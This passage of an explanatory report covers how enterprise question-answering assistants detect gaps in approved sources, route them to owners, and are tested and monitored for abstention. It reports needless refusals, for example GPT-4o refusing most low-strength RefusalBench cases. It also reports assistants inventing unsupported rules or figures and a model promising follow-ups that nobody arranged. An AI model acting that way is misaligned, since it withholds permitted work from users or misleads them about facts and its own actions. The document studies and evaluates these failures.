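**Regulated advice** is the hardest of these to settle. A strong model may be accurate about law or medicine, and a user who can't reach a professional may be better off with general information than with none. But the right answer often depends on details the user hasn't mentioned, and errors can do serious harm. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to quote the approved source's general guidance on such cases and leave the decision about this customer to someone qualified. If the source doesn't cover them, the assistant should say so and name the person to ask.

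## What should the system do when it finds a gap?

Abstaining prevents a wrong answer but doesn't fill the gap in the sources, so the next person who asks the same question gets the same refusal. The system's response to the gap should depend on who can fill it.

| What is missing | Who can supply it | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of the question | The user | Ask | Which quarter the user means |
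| A definition, rule, relationship or record | The source's owner | Abstain and request an addition | The link between policies and brokers |
| Something that nobody knows or ever recorded | Nobody | Refuse and refer | Next year's flood losses |

The owner is the person or team with authority over the source, such as the head of underwriting for the manual. An enrichment request asks the owner to add information that a question showed was missing. Conflicts between sources also go to the owner, while failed searches go to an engineer.

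Asking the user is the quickest remedy, but it helps only if the reply would make the question answerable. Suppose the assistant responds to the question about broker-sold flood policies by asking which brokers the underwriter means. The underwriter names three, and the assistant then reports that the data does not link policies to brokers. The system should therefore look for gaps in the source before it asks the user for details.

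Even when nobody can close the gap, the assistant can often name someone who can help. There is no record of next year's flood losses, for example, but the insurer's actuaries may have a forecast.

### Training a model to answer, ask or abstain

In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a model to choose between three actions. In one example, an employee asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The source says employees qualify after two years of continuous service, and the system replies "yes", but this employee has worked for only fourteen months. The system should have asked about length of service before answering.

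For each question q, Baidya lists the details that the system knows, V_known, and the details that it still needs, V_missing. The incompleteness of the question is

I(q) = |V_missing| / (|V_known| + |V_missing|)

If the system knows three details and needs one more, I(q) is 0.25. The right action is then:

- **Answer** if nothing is missing and the evidence supports a complete answer.
- **Ask** if something is missing that the user could plausibly supply. Baidya calls such a gap recoverable.
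- **Abstain** if something is missing that no reply from the user could supply.

The system has no option to ask the source's owner, so it handles a missing company rule the same way as a fact that nobody knows.

Baidya first built three systems around Mistral 7B, a small open model, without training it further. The second improved the search and had the model check its own decision. The third used rules to choose the action before the model wrote anything. Baidya tested these systems on 900 cases, 300 for each action. Baidya then trained Mistral 7B further on 9,000 examples as a planner that chooses the action, and tested it on 5,218 other cases.

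| System | Ask cases recognised | Abstain cases recognised | "Hallucination rate" | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 2.0% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 26.7% |
| Better search and self-check | 12.0% | 9.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| Rules choose the action | 40.0% | 13.3% | 33.8% | 35.3% |
| Trained planner | Not reported | 58.1% | Not reported | 55.6% |

For each action, F1 combines recall (how many of the cases that call for the action the model identifies) and precision (how often the model is right when it chooses the action). The last column averages F1 over the three actions.

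The paper's summary misleadingly credits the trained planner with raising the recognition of Abstain cases from 13.3 to 58.1 percent and lowering the hallucination rate from 42.7 to 33.8 percent. The 13.3 percent comes from the rule-based system, and basic RAG had already reached 26 percent. The 33.8 percent also comes from the rule-based system, which had no extra training.

The reported hallucination rates match the share of all cases in which the system chose to answer when it should have asked or abstained, and do not count false statements. By that measure, the planner's F1 for the Answer action implies a rate of at most about 20 percent on its own test, so the planner probably did better than the summary suggests.

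But its test was also easier. For each case, software used the correct action to prepare the planner's input, which included a list of missing details and some links from a knowledge graph. When the correct action was Answer, the software left the list empty and removed every link that marked something as unknown. It also discarded Answer cases that had no links. The planner could therefore learn to infer the correct action partly from the form of its input. A deployed system could not prepare input this way because it would not know the correct action in advance.

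The planner also did much worse in conversations. It chose the right action for 78.4 percent of single questions but 25.6 percent of questions that followed earlier turns, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. Baidya attributes this to a length limit that cut off the earlier turns. A company could not use the planner in this form, because asking the user for a detail always leads to another turn.

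### Is training the only remedy?

Baidya argues that changes to the prompt, the search or the surrounding software cannot produce this behaviour, because the tendency to answer is built into the model, but the experiment does not establish this. The untrained systems did not receive the prepared lists and links, so the planner's lead may come from its input as much as from its training. Without any training, the rules alone raised recognition of Ask cases from 2 to 40 percent.

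Evidence from other models also suggests that training may not be necessary. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, adding one sentence to the prompt stopped most of Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported claims on open parts. That model is about the same size as Mistral 7B, but its task was simpler because it only had to choose between answering and abstaining. Training may well help a small model with the three-way choice, but a company with access to a current large model should try a clear instruction and a few examples first.

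Some of the training examples also confuse the user with the source's owner. In one, a user asks how an album sold, and the planner learns to reply, "Regarding album: could you specify sales performance?", which asks the user for the information they wanted. In practice, Baidya's software treats a gap as recoverable if it can attach a placeholder to something in the graph. Being able to do so shows that the graph contains a related topic, but not that the user knows the missing fact. A company that writes its own examples should label each gap by who could fill it.

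### Partial and less specific answers

A question with several parts may need a different action for each part. The underwriter asked for a loss ratio and a renewal rule, and a gap in one is no reason to withhold the other. The system can split the question, as Certify does, and answer the parts that the source supports.

The system can also answer one part of a question in less detail. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) takes its title from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described two norms of cooperative conversation, that speakers should give as much information as the occasion requires and that they should assert only what they know. When the two conflict, a speaker can make a more general claim. Someone who does not know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria can still say he was born in Australia.

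To test whether language models do this, the researchers gave them unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". They also replaced the real names with similar invented ones, so that no specific completion could be right. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, which let them confirm that a sample of the invented names rarely appeared in that data.

A simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones using the models' internal activity. It scored above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters, where guessing scores 0.5. Another classifier could predict, just before the completion, whether it would be specific or general. The models' internal activity therefore contained both pieces of information needed to retreat to a general answer. But the models rarely used this information, and mostly completed the sentence with a specific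 place whether the name was real or invented. Srinivas and colleagues also found that the larger models gave a wrong specific completion a higher probability than correct general ones.

A current assistant may behave differently, because Pythia models only continue text, have had no training in following instructions, and have at most 12 billion parameters. Some of the general completions were also oddly worded. People seldom write that someone "was born in his hometown", so a model may assign that phrase a low probability because of its wording. Still, the result suggests that a company should explicitly ask for less specific answers rather than rely on the model to produce them unprompted.

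*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure called selective abstraction. Software scores the model's confidence in each piece of a long answer and replaces pieces that score below a threshold with more general ones instead of deleting them. A higher threshold makes the answer less detailed but more reliable, so the company can set it as it would set a threshold for abstaining.

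When an assistant answers only from approved sources, those sources must support the general claim too. The insurer's semantic layer can calculate that flood policies with no agent had a loss ratio of 60 percent last quarter. This figure combines broker and direct sales, so it is less specific than the question but closer to it than the 50 percent for all flood policies. However, an underwriter in a hurry may mistake it for the broker figure, which is 70 percent in the example. The ratio for all flood policies is safer to offer because it is harder to mistake for something else.

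### A good reply to the underwriter

A good reply to both of the underwriter's questions might read:

> I can't calculate the loss ratio for broker-sold flood policies because the data does not link policies to brokers. The ratio for all flood policies last quarter was 50 percent ($500,000 of incurred losses divided by $1,000,000 of earned premiums), but the broker figure could be higher or lower. I did not find a rule on renewing flood policies. The renewal table in the underwriting manual lists fire, theft and motor. I suggest asking the head of underwriting before you renew. I have asked the data team to link policies to brokers, and the head of underwriting to add a flood rule to the manual. I will message you when either is done.

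The reply names both missing elements and sends each to the person who can supply it. It includes the formula, so an underwriter who normally adds expenses to the losses will notice the difference. It states only that the search found no flood rule and leaves out what other insurers do.

The last paragraph is acceptable only if the software has sent the requests and will send the messages. A model that has learned to write helpful replies may promise a follow-up that nobody has arranged, which is another unsupported claim. The software should add that paragraph itself after creating the requests.

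### From a refusal to a better source

Many companies already pass unanswered questions to an expert but lose the answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an invented example. An employee asks an HR assistant whether parental leave also applies to adoption, and the policy does not say. An HR specialist answers by email, and three weeks later another employee asks the same thing. The paper proposes sending the HR team a short question with fixed choices (the same as for biological parents, different, or case by case) and storing the reply in the knowledge base.

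This is quick, but it can turn the first reply from any team member into company policy. A fuller procedure has seven steps:

1. **Record the question and the missing element.** The record for the underwriter's first question would contain its wording, the sources and versions that the system checked, and the missing element: a link between policies and brokers.
2. **Merge duplicates.** Software groups the records by missing element, not by wording. "Which brokers bring us the worst flood losses?" and "Do customers who come through brokers stay longer?" look different, but both need the same link.
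3. **Rank the requests** by how often users need the element and what it would cost to add.
4. **Draft an addition.** A model or an analyst writes the new definition, rule or link.
5. **Get the owner's approval.** The owner accepts, corrects or rejects the draft, and the system records who decided and when.
6. **Retest.** Software runs the original question again, along with the merged ones and some older questions that already worked. A new "sold by broker" link could, for instance, lead the model to use it for questions about agents.
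7. **Answer the original user,** with the new source and its date.

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a working WhatsApp chatbot that uses several of these steps. It answers medical questions from community health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. When its approved documents do not contain an answer, software sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers. GPT-4 combines their replies, and the health worker receives the most common answer. If there is a tie or fewer than three relevant replies, the software asks more nurse-midwives. Doctors approve any addition to the documents.

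The doctors approve only the addition, so the health worker gets a reply sooner, but no doctor has checked it. An insurer could do the same for a low-risk question, such as where to send a form. For a question about a renewal rule, the underwriter should wait for the owner.

The researchers ran ASHABot with 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives for two months and interviewed them afterward. Most of the nurse-midwives learned something by contributing answers, but they worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for what they wrote. The interviews are evidence of how people experience such a system, but they do not show whether the nurse-midwives' answers reduced later refusals.

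### Checking that the gap is real

An earlier trial of ASHABot shows why the first step should include checking whether the search worked properly. Test users asked 374 questions, and the chatbot answered "I don't know" to 75 of them. Most of these failures came from errors in speech recognition and translation. In one case, the software translated "ASHA", the health workers' job title, from Hindi into English as "hope". If the system had turned all 75 into enrichment requests, experts would have spent much of their time writing answers that the documents already contained.

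A company can also look for gaps before launch. Ramjee and colleagues collected 197 questions that health workers often asked and found that ASHABot could not answer 76 of them, mainly because the documents lacked the information. The team added documents on those topics before any health worker used the system. An insurer could do the same with a few months of emails to its underwriting desk.

### Ranking the requests

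The most frequent request is not always the best one to start with. Suppose, as before, that a right answer saves the underwriter $20 of work and an abstention that explains the gap saves $4. Closing the gap is then worth $16 each time somebody asks, if the new answers are right. The costs below are invented:

| Addition | Questions per month | Monthly gain | Cost to add | Monthly upkeep | Time to recover the cost |
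|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link policies to brokers | 30 | $480 | $3,000 | $80 | 7.5 months |
| Write down the flood renewal rule | 5 | $80 | $100 | $0 | 1.25 months |

Users ask about brokers six times as often as they ask about renewals, but the company should document the renewal rule first because the head of underwriting only has to write down an existing decision. This would take far more work if the company had not yet decided. The number of questions can also understate demand, because people stop asking an assistant that keeps refusing.

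Ranking matters because owners have limited time. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a hospital chatbot whose answers experts were supposed to verify. Over 24 weeks, they left the answers to about 25 percent of logistical questions unverified, compared with about 1 percent of medical ones. They also never sent some corrections, despite reminders. An insurer that sends every refusal to the head of underwriting should expect some requests to go unanswered too, so each request needs a named owner, a deadline and a backup if the owner does not respond.

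### Competency questions

Ontology builders have long used questions to decide what an ontology should contain. In 1995, Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox introduced competency questions, the questions that an ontology must be able to answer. The TOVE project's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology* lists the steps of their method:

1. Describe the situations that the ontology should help with.
2. Write the questions that it must answer in those situations, in ordinary language.
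3. Define its terms in formal logic.
4. Rewrite the questions using those terms.
5. Add definitions and rules that fix what the terms mean.

The competency questions define the ontology's scope, and an enrichment request is a competency question that arrives after launch. If nobody can complete the fourth step for a question, the ontology lacks a term. A general form of the insurance underwriter's question is, "What was the loss ratio for a given line of business, type of seller and quarter?" An engineer who tries to write this as a query finds terms for the ratio, the line and the quarter, but nothing that links a policy to a broker.

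A question can also reveal the asker's assumptions. *Towards Competency Question-driven Ontology* (2014) gives the example "Who passed CMSC 420 in the fall semester of 1991?" If the university did not teach the course that semester, the system should say so, because answering "nobody" is unhelpful. The paper applies this idea to ontologies. The underwriter's question presupposes that brokers can sell policies, and if the ontology cannot express this, it does not fit its users' questions. Software can test such assumptions one by one and report the first that fails.

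### Having a model draft the addition

*OntoExtend* (Lippolis, Saeedizade et al., 2026) tests whether a language model can write the missing part of an ontology from a competency question. The system first searches the existing ontology for the 20 classes and relationships most similar to the question. It then gives these to a language model with an instruction to reuse them and add only what is missing. Finally, software checks the draft's syntax, removes duplicates and merges the draft into the ontology.

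For the test, the researchers deleted parts of two real ontologies and wrote 39 competency questions about the deleted parts. One ontology came from an EU project on the circular economy and the other from the manufacturer Bosch. OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-5 each drafted an addition to the ontology for every question.

Two engineers checked whether someone could now write a query to answer each question, and found that they could for all 39. The drafts contained almost no unneeded terms. Six other engineers, three for each ontology, rated the drafts from 1 to 5:

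| | Bosch | EU project |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, o1-preview | 4.91 | 3.69 |
| Correctness, GPT-5 | 4.96 | 3.66 |
| Completeness, o1-preview | 4.56 | 3.11 |
| Completeness, GPT-5 | 4.54 | 2.94 |

A completeness score of 4 means an engineer has to change up to 10 percent of the draft, and a score of 3 means 11 to 25 percent. The EU drafts therefore needed moderate revision even though they had all passed the query test. Some failed to connect new classes to existing ones, and others used overly narrow names or wrong restrictions. A successful query shows that the ontology can express the question, but the new terms may still have the wrong meaning, so the owner has to read the draft.

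Lippolis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the questions. Domain experts and engineers had written the Bosch questions together and already settled the main design choices, while the EU questions left those choices to the model. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different ontologies, raters and output formats. It still makes sense to put as much detail as possible into an enrichment request. For example, "Link each policy to at most one broker, separately from its agent" specifies relationships that "Add brokers" leaves open.

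Adding a relationship to an ontology also does not create the data behind it. If no table records which broker sold each policy, a correctly defined "sold by broker" relationship will return nothing, and the assistant may then wrongly report that brokers sold no flood policies. The three data models that a language model wrote in the dbt Labs test worked because the data was already in the database. Before approving an addition, the owner should therefore check that the records exist and are complete.

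### Storing a model's guesses in the source

Some systems fill the gap without involving the owner. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), a workshop paper from the VLDB database conference, describes one that writes its own additions and then answers from them. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used Samyama, a graph database they developed.

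When the graph lacks a type of equipment, such as an electric motor, a language model writes commands that add the equipment's typical faults and the sensors that detect them. The database runs the commands and tags each new item "LLM-derived". The system then answers the question from the enlarged graph. It reuses the stored items for later questions about electric motors, without another call to generate them.

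The test had 88 questions about ten types of equipment that the graph lacked. The model added 201 tagged items, and another model judged 72 of the 88 answers (81.8 percent) acceptable. The results were weakest for electric motors, with five of nine answers accepted, and reciprocating engines, with six of ten. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also report that the share of equipment types the system could answer about rose from zero to 100 percent, but this only means that the graph now contained something about each type. They found that the model tended to leave out faults rather than invent them. They did not compare the system with the same model answering directly, so the results may show only that the model knows a fair amount about machinery.

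There is a reasonable case for this approach. How motors fail is public engineering knowledge, and a maintenance worker may need an answer within a minute, too soon to wait for a committee to meet. Storing the answer also makes it consistent. If a model improvises a new answer for each user, two people may get different lists of faults, and nobody can correct both. With a stored list, an engineer can find every tagged item, and fixing one improves all later answers that use it.

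Storing a guess makes it look like a fact, so it can mislead everyone who asks afterwards, not just the user who received the original reply. Suppose the insurer's assistant adds a flood renewal limit of 60 percent to the graph, tagged "LLM-derived". A month later, another underwriter asks for the limit. The model's query retrieves the limit but not its tag, and the structural checks all pass because the term now exists in the graph. The assistant reports 60 percent as it would report any approved rule, and someone copies it into a training document.

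Health workers who used ASHABot came to treat the chatbot as an authority and let its answers influence their decisions, partly because it told them when it had no answer. A system that refuses some questions may therefore earn more trust for the answers it does give, including any based on a stored guess.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that generated facts can be wrong, but leave checking them against an authority, such as an engineering standard, to future work. *From Static Bibliometrics to Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Hammoud, 2026) proposes checking them before anyone uses them. Everything a model generates stays provisional until its structure and evidence have been checked, it has been compared with other sources and, in selected cases, an expert has reviewed it. Hammoud designed this process for research statistics and has not tested it, but keeping unchecked drafts separate from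 usable facts would also suit a company. Software can store the drafts in an area that ordinary queries cannot read, so excluding them does not depend on every query checking a tag.

A third approach replaces some of the human review with tests against the data. *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes classes and links for a large collection of files, and a separate verifier runs experiments on the files before accepting each proposal. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system beat the best of five rivals by 3.3 to 10.8 points, depending on the model. The comparison covers whole systems, so it does not show how much the verifier contributed.

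Data can resolve only some gaps. A verifier could support a proposed link between policies and brokers by checking whether the numbers in a column match the broker directory, though agent numbers might match too, since the insurer numbers both from 1. But no test on past policies can establish that the company accepts flood renewals up to a 60 percent loss ratio, even if staff have always behaved that way. For links that the data can confirm, automatic testing followed by a quick approval is enough. Public technical facts can go into a separate, visibly labelled collection. The company's own rules and definitions should stay out of the source until the owner approves them.

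### When a request is not worth making

Some gaps should stay open. The simplest case is a gap that affects only a rarely asked question. If the broker link were needed only once a month, it would bring in $16 and cost $80 to maintain. The assistant should tell the underwriter which link is missing and refer them to an analyst. It should still record the question, because ten rare questions may need the same element. Severity can also outweigh frequency, so the manual should include a rule for a major flood even if nobody asks about it for years.

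Facts that change quickly do not belong in a manual either. If an owner adds today's number of open flood claims, the assistant will give a wrong answer tomorrow. The right request is for a connection to the claims database, so that the assistant can look up the number each time. If that is not possible, the assistant should refer the user to the team that has the current figure.

Other answers apply to only one person. In the hospital chatbot, about 9 percent of the answers that experts marked as incorrect were to questions about a particular patient, such as which lens the surgeon would use. The experts could correct these answers for the patient but could not add the corrections to the shared source, where they would have been wrong for other patients. The chatbot had no access to patients' records. A company could give its assistant controlled access to individual records, but should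 not copy their contents into a common manual.

Finally, the information may exist, but the person asking may have no right to see it. Suppose an underwriter asks whether a named colleague is under investigation. Adding the answer to a shared source would breach confidentiality, and even a refusal can reveal too much, since "You do not have permission to see this investigation" confirms that there is one. The assistant should give the same reply whether or not a record exists, such as "I can't answer questions about individual staff matters. Please contact HR." The software should also keep the question out of the shared list of enrichment requests, where everyone who works on the sources would see the colleague's name.

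## How can an organisation test its abstention policy?

Most teams test an assistant on questions they know the source can answer. If the source has no rule on flood renewals, such a test won't include a question about them, so an assistant that would invent a rule can score as well as one that would say it found none.

In this invented example, the insurer tests two assistants on 100 questions, of which its sources can answer 80:

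| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right answers | 68 | 68 |
| Answerable questions: wrong answers | 10 | 2 |
| Answerable questions: abstentions | 2 | 10 |
| Out-of-scope questions: answers | 18 | 2 |
| Out-of-scope questions: abstentions | 2 | 18 |

Both assistants get 85 percent of the answerable questions right, but they differ on four other measures. Any answer to an out-of-scope question counts as wrong here, because the source does not support it.

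| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (answers as a share of all questions) | 96% | 72% |
| Selective risk (wrong answers as a share of all answers) | 29.2% | 5.6% |
| Correct abstention (abstentions as a share of out-of-scope questions) | 10% | 90% |
| Needless abstention (abstentions as a share of answerable questions) | 2.5% | 12.5% |

A company needs all four measures because a system can easily get a perfect score on one. For example, a system that refuses every question scores 100 percent on correct abstention, and a system that answers every question has no needless abstentions.

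Coverage and selective risk also depend on the mix of questions in the test. If only 5 percent of the questions were out of scope, assistant A's selective risk would fall from 29.2 to 16.9 percent with no change in its behaviour. The two abstention rates would stay the same, so a company can use them to work out the risk for the mix of questions its own users ask.

The tester also has to decide when abstaining is correct. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) counts abstention as correct only if both the supplied passages and the model's memory would give a wrong answer. A company that wants answers only from its manual should ignore the model's memory when labelling the questions.

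Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, count hedges separately from answers and refusals. A hedge admits that evidence is missing but still offers related or speculative information. They tested several systems on 100 expert-reviewed questions about Korean policy reports, ten of them unanswerable. Their own system, a chain of five language-model agents, tended to hedge on the unanswerable questions. Plain RAG refused them, but also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. If the only labels had been "answer" and "refusal", the comparison would have depended on how the grader classified the hedges.

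Ten unanswerable questions are too few to measure a system's failure rate. A system that answers a quarter of such questions has a 6 percent chance of refusing all ten. If a system refuses 100 out of 100, its true failure rate is probably below 3 percent.

### Making questions that the source cannot answer

Testers have four main ways to make out-of-scope questions:

| Method | In the insurer's case | Main weakness |
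|---|---|---|
| Alter a passage | Delete the fire limit from the renewal table, then ask for it | The edit may leave clues or look unlike a real gap |
| Remove a document | Take the renewal page out of the index, then ask about fire | Another document or the model's memory may still supply the answer |
| Ask about later events | Ask about a product launched after the manual's date | A newer model may have learned about it in training |
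| Plant a question known to have no answer | Ask for the flood renewal rule | The wording may give it away |

An organisation that alters a passage to test abstention has to remove the answer rather than replace it with a wrong one. Inserting a wrong answer tests whether the model notices errors, which was the harder task in Setiawan's experiment.

Removing evidence can make the test too easy. Chen and colleagues warn that removal can leave clues, such as the position of the remaining evidence. Kochergin and Konovalov mention a public test in which every unanswerable item lacked reference passages, so a system could score well by abstaining whenever it received none.

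Removing passages can also fail to create a gap. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. Its two search systems still answered about a tenth of the questions correctly, either from other documents or from memory. A tester who counts only wrong answers would miss the correct answers that came from memory.

Events after a collection's cut-off date create real gaps in it, as in the Minecraft study. Its researchers also dropped questions that contained a month, a year or words such as "new" and "recently", because these would have revealed which items came after the cut-off. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to other collections. Its software finds recent outside articles on the same topics and has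 a model write questions that need at least one fact from them. It then searches the original collection and drops any question that the ten best passages can answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o still answered 12 to 19 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 26 to 39 percent of the unanswerable questions generated by the earlier method in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). Such leaks will probably grow as developers train new models on more recent text, so an organisation needs to regularly replace a test based on dates.

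Unanswerable questions planted in a test can be too easy to spot. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found this with automatically generated ones, and paid people to write more than 50,000 that resembled answerable questions. A strong system of the time scored 86 percent on the original reading test and 66 percent on the version that included these questions.

The wording of real users' questions can also reveal whether they are answerable. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) gave models each question without its passage and had them predict whether it was answerable. They were right more than 70 percent of the time on two sets of naturally occurring questions, compared with 63 percent on the set by Rajpurkar and colleagues. One clue was a phrase such as "which of the following", which makes no sense without the list. A company can run the same check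 on its own test. If a model can tell which questions are answerable without seeing the manual, a good score doesn't show that the assistant checks the manual.

The best supplement is a set of real questions that the assistant refused or that users complained about. These match what people ask, but they leave out questions where the assistant improvised an answer and nobody noticed.

### Altered passages in RefusalBench

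Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 176 instructions for introducing a flaw into a question or its passages. The flaws are of six types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The passage does not name the chief executive |
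| False premise | The question is about a "Mars division" that does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage has two people's salaries |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage has only their dimensions |

Each type of flaw comes in three strengths. A low-strength flaw adds slight uncertainty, but a competent model should still answer, so these cases measure needless abstention. The model should refuse when the flaw is of medium or high strength.

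The benchmark has one set of 1,600 cases with a single source passage each and another of 1,506 cases with ten passages each. Four language models wrote the altered cases, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. An expert then checked 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1 percent of one sample and 88.3 percent of the other. Leading models had answered all the original questions correctly, so a failure on an altered case is likely to come from the flaw introduced into it.

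The researchers tested more than 30 models, none newer than 2025. Each model had to either answer or return a code for the type of flaw. Refusal accuracy counts a refusal only if the code is right, so it understates how often the models refused. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with one passage, at 73.0 percent, but it scored only 36.1 percent with ten. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with ten passages, at 47.4 percent.

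GPT-4o's results show why the two skills need separate scores. With one passage, it answered only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused. But it also refused 62.8 percent of the low-strength cases, and it named the right flaw in only 54.1 percent of its correct refusals. OpenAI's o4-mini refused fewer of the low-strength cases, 17.8 percent, but answered 21.5 percent of the questions it should have refused. Both models would probably refuse fewer ordinary questions, because every low-strength case contains a deliberate oddity.

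With one passage, the models were best at identifying missing information, scoring 76 to 98 percent, and worst at identifying the wrong level of detail, where the top score was 31.1 percent. But they also used "missing information" as a default label for other flaws. GPT-4o scored 98.2 percent on that type and below 52 percent on every other, so its high score may partly reflect overuse of the label.

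A wrong reason for abstaining matters if the company uses it to decide who should act. Suppose two approved memos define the loss ratio differently, and the assistant reports that the definition is missing. The finance department then receives a request to write a definition, although it already has two that conflict.

According to the paper's summary, neither size nor longer reasoning improves performance. The evidence on reasoning comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which gained less than a point. The results on size are mixed. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, while the Qwen models stayed below 17 percent at every size.

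Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that artificial flaws may not capture how messy real documents are, and that four models can share a blind spot. They also gave each model a fixed set of passages, so the benchmark does not test how well an assistant searches for them. A company should run its own out-of-scope questions through the whole assistant, including the search.

### Three commercial products and 18 accidental gaps

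In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested finished products. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products they compared.

One evaluation used 1,000 short factual questions from a public dataset. The evaluators collected one web document for each question and loaded the same 1,000 documents into products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. When they checked the documents, they found no answers to 18 of the questions. They kept these as "canaries", questions that a system should decline if it answers only from its documents. Nobody wrote these questions to be unanswerable, so their wording is unlikely to reveal that they are.

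Each product received every question three times. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, so the penalty c was 4. Any answer to a canary also scored −4, even if it was true. Three language models graded the answers without being told which product each came from.

| | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
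| Canaries answered | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Needless abstention (calculated from the paper's counts) | About 2% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average score per question | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Google's answered 53 of the 54 canary trials. It also gave the most correct answers overall, so a buyer who compared only that total would have chosen it. The difference between the other two on canaries comes from one question in 18, so it isn't evidence that either is better.

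Google's product answered the canary questions even though its prompt included an instruction to rely on the documents and wording for declining. A similar instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. The results may differ because Google's model had already learned many of the facts in training, as 33 of its 53 canary answers were true. A company can't assume that such an instruction works until it has tested the finished product.

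The commercial tie is a reason for caution, but the results do not obviously favour the authors' employer. Its product had the lowest average score of the three and was the only one not given the instruction to decline. In addition, do Rosario and colleagues have published the answers and the judges' votes.

The average scores are less useful than the separate rates, because canaries made up only 1.8 percent of the questions. If a fifth of the questions were out of scope and each product behaved as before, the scores would be about 0.54 for OpenAI, 0.50 for CustomGPT.ai and −0.08 for Google. This projection relies on only 18 questions, but Google's rate is so far from the others that it probably would drop to last place. The study used only public facts, so it does not show how often the products would invent an answer about private documents.

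### Refusing while following other instructions

A production prompt usually contains many instructions about format, tone and length, which may compete with the instruction to abstain. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), at the telecommunications company China Mobile, tested this with 13 models in *EnterpriseRAG*. They added an average of 8.4 instructions to each of 491 real queries in fields such as energy, medicine and law. They then built 983 cases with flawed retrieval: 447 with irrelevant documents mixed in, 227 with information missing and 309 with conflicting documents.

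On the gap cases, the refusal rate ranged from 6.6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 42.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The thinking version of the larger Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version.

All 13 models recognised conflicts more often when the prompt included an explicit rule for missing or conflicting information, but only two showed a statistically significant change in refusals. The rules were not assigned at random, so the cases with and without them may differ in other ways.

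These refusal rates are much lower than the near-perfect ones in the studies that gave a short, strict instruction. Competing instructions are a plausible cause, but the study did not run the same gap cases without them. The grading may also contribute, because the judge scored each reply as a refusal or not, with no category for a reply that answers the supported part and names what is missing. The researchers constructed 215 of the 227 gaps, but their check that constructed cases resemble natural ones covered only conflicts. They also did not report needless abstention, so the model with the highest refusal rate may not be the best.

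The paper's main claim is about how well models follow instructions. With irrelevant documents in the prompt, the best model followed 83.8 percent of individual instructions but followed all of them in only 26.8 percent of its replies. Most of this drop, which Miao and colleagues call a collapse, is expected when a reply must satisfy several instructions at once. A model that follows each of 8.4 instructions with a probability of 0.838, independently of the others, will follow all of them about 23 percent of the time.

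An organisation should test abstention with the full production prompt. If an insurer's template starts every reply with "Loss ratio: __ percent", a model may fill in a number because the format requires one. The template should permit "not available", and the test should include questions for which that is the correct entry.

### Monitoring after release

No test set anticipates everything users will ask, so staff need to keep reviewing real replies, both answers and refusals. Suppose the assistant gives 900 answers and 100 refusals in a month. A random sample of 100 replies would include only about ten refusals, so staff instead review 100 of the answers and all the refusals. They find five wrong answers and 30 needless refusals, which suggests the assistant gave about 45 wrong answers that month.

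A reviewer judging a refusal has to check the original source, because the transcript shows only what the search returned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about programming assistants, recommends reviewing ordinary, flagged and borderline cases. Staff who review only flagged replies will never find the errors that the monitoring software misses. The paper also recommends storing the threshold and the grader version with each reviewed case. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors comes from the assistant or from stricter grading.

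The company should track the mix of questions, since a change in the mix can raise the error rate by itself. It should also count abstentions separately for each type of question. A sudden fall in abstentions on broker questions could mean that someone has added the missing link to the data, or that a new model has started to improvise.

When a team updates any part of the system, it can compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of questions. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as

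D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

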